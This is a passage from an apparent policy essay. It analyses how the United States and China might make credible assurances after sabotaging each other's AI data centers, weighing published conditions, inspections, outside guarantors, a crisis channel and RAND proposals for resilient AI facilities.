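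Vagueness of this kind can strengthen a threat, because a cautious rival stays well away from the line, but it weakens an assurance. The countries the generals were addressing can satisfy them by not attacking the American power grid, but a state developing AI cannot tell how much progress is too much unless someone tells it. After a strike, it needs to know even more precisely what will end the attacks. Schelling's complaint that governments neglect to say what would satisfy them applies here. A condition such as "the attacks will end when inspectors confirm that this data center is no longer doing automated research" would at least let everyone see whether the attacker had kept its word, though a dishonest attacker would suffer for breaking it only if others were ready to punish the breach.

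An outside guarantor would have the same trouble as in the Iranian case, since no country is strong enough to restrain the United States or China by force. AI hardware offers an unusual source of leverage, because a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands and elsewhere make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Their governments could threaten to cut off an attacker that resumed its sabotage, but they depend on the United States for their defense. They could hardly punish Washington for breaking a promise to Beijing, and China would not regard them as neutral if they promised to restrain the Americans. The guarantor would also have to decide who caused each new failure at the target's data centers, and Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attribution harder by imitating the habits of other countries' hackers.

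Abecassis calls for research on combining threats with inducements and credible assurances that states will share the benefits of AI. As with payments in nuclear bargains, an offer is better evidence of limited aims if the attacker cannot take it back. The attacker could end remote access to a model within minutes. Chips or model weights would be more convincing, since the target could keep them and use them to catch up. But an attacker that struck because it thought advanced AI was dangerous in anyone's hands would not want to give its rival a powerful model. It could share medicines or scientific results more safely, though these would reassure the target less because they would do little to restore its position.

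Combining these steps would therefore work better than taking any one alone. The strongest combination these proposals suggest is a pause that lasts until the target has rebuilt, inspectors in the attacker's own facilities, and a published condition for ending the attacks. The inspections are the weak point. Without them, the target would have to take the pause on trust, and governments would need to agree on them before a crisis, because a state that has just bombed another's data centers could not set up an inspection system quickly.

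### Direct talks, and programs that can survive an attack

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, Washington announced a US-China channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. After an unexplained failure at a data center, a prompt denial or admission of error through such a channel might prevent retaliation. A similar line in Syria helped American and Russian officers avoid each other because neither side wanted a collision.

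The channel could do much less for a promise that the program can recover. A state that was secretly continuing its sabotage would use the channel to deny it, in the same words as an innocent state. Talks could still help if they produced agreed conditions or inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing dialogue to clarify which projects each government would consider intolerable, and it could also clarify what each would accept as enough.

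Two 2026 proposals from RAND are meant to reduce the need for such promises. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI programs. He concedes that there is too little trust for the pledges to solve the problem alone, and treats them as a base for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. He relies more on resilience, with each country dispersing, concealing and defending its AI facilities and keeping the ability to retaliate, so that neither could expect to gain by striking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the American AI system more resilient, and does not seek to restrict the pace of progress.

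Resilience would help a target as stored centrifuges helped Iran after 2015. A state that can rebuild quickly loses less by trusting an attacker that turns out to be lying, so it can accept a weaker promise. But the hidden and dispersed data centers that make a program resilient would also be hard to inspect, and a rival could not easily confirm that they had stopped work during a pause. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr would accept less visibility in return for less vulnerability. His approach makes more sense if superintelligence arrives gradually, since a hidden program could not then gain a decisive lead in a few months. If it could, each government would have to worry about what the other was building in secret, and the target would find a promise of delay hardest to believe when it most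 needed to know whether the promise was true.
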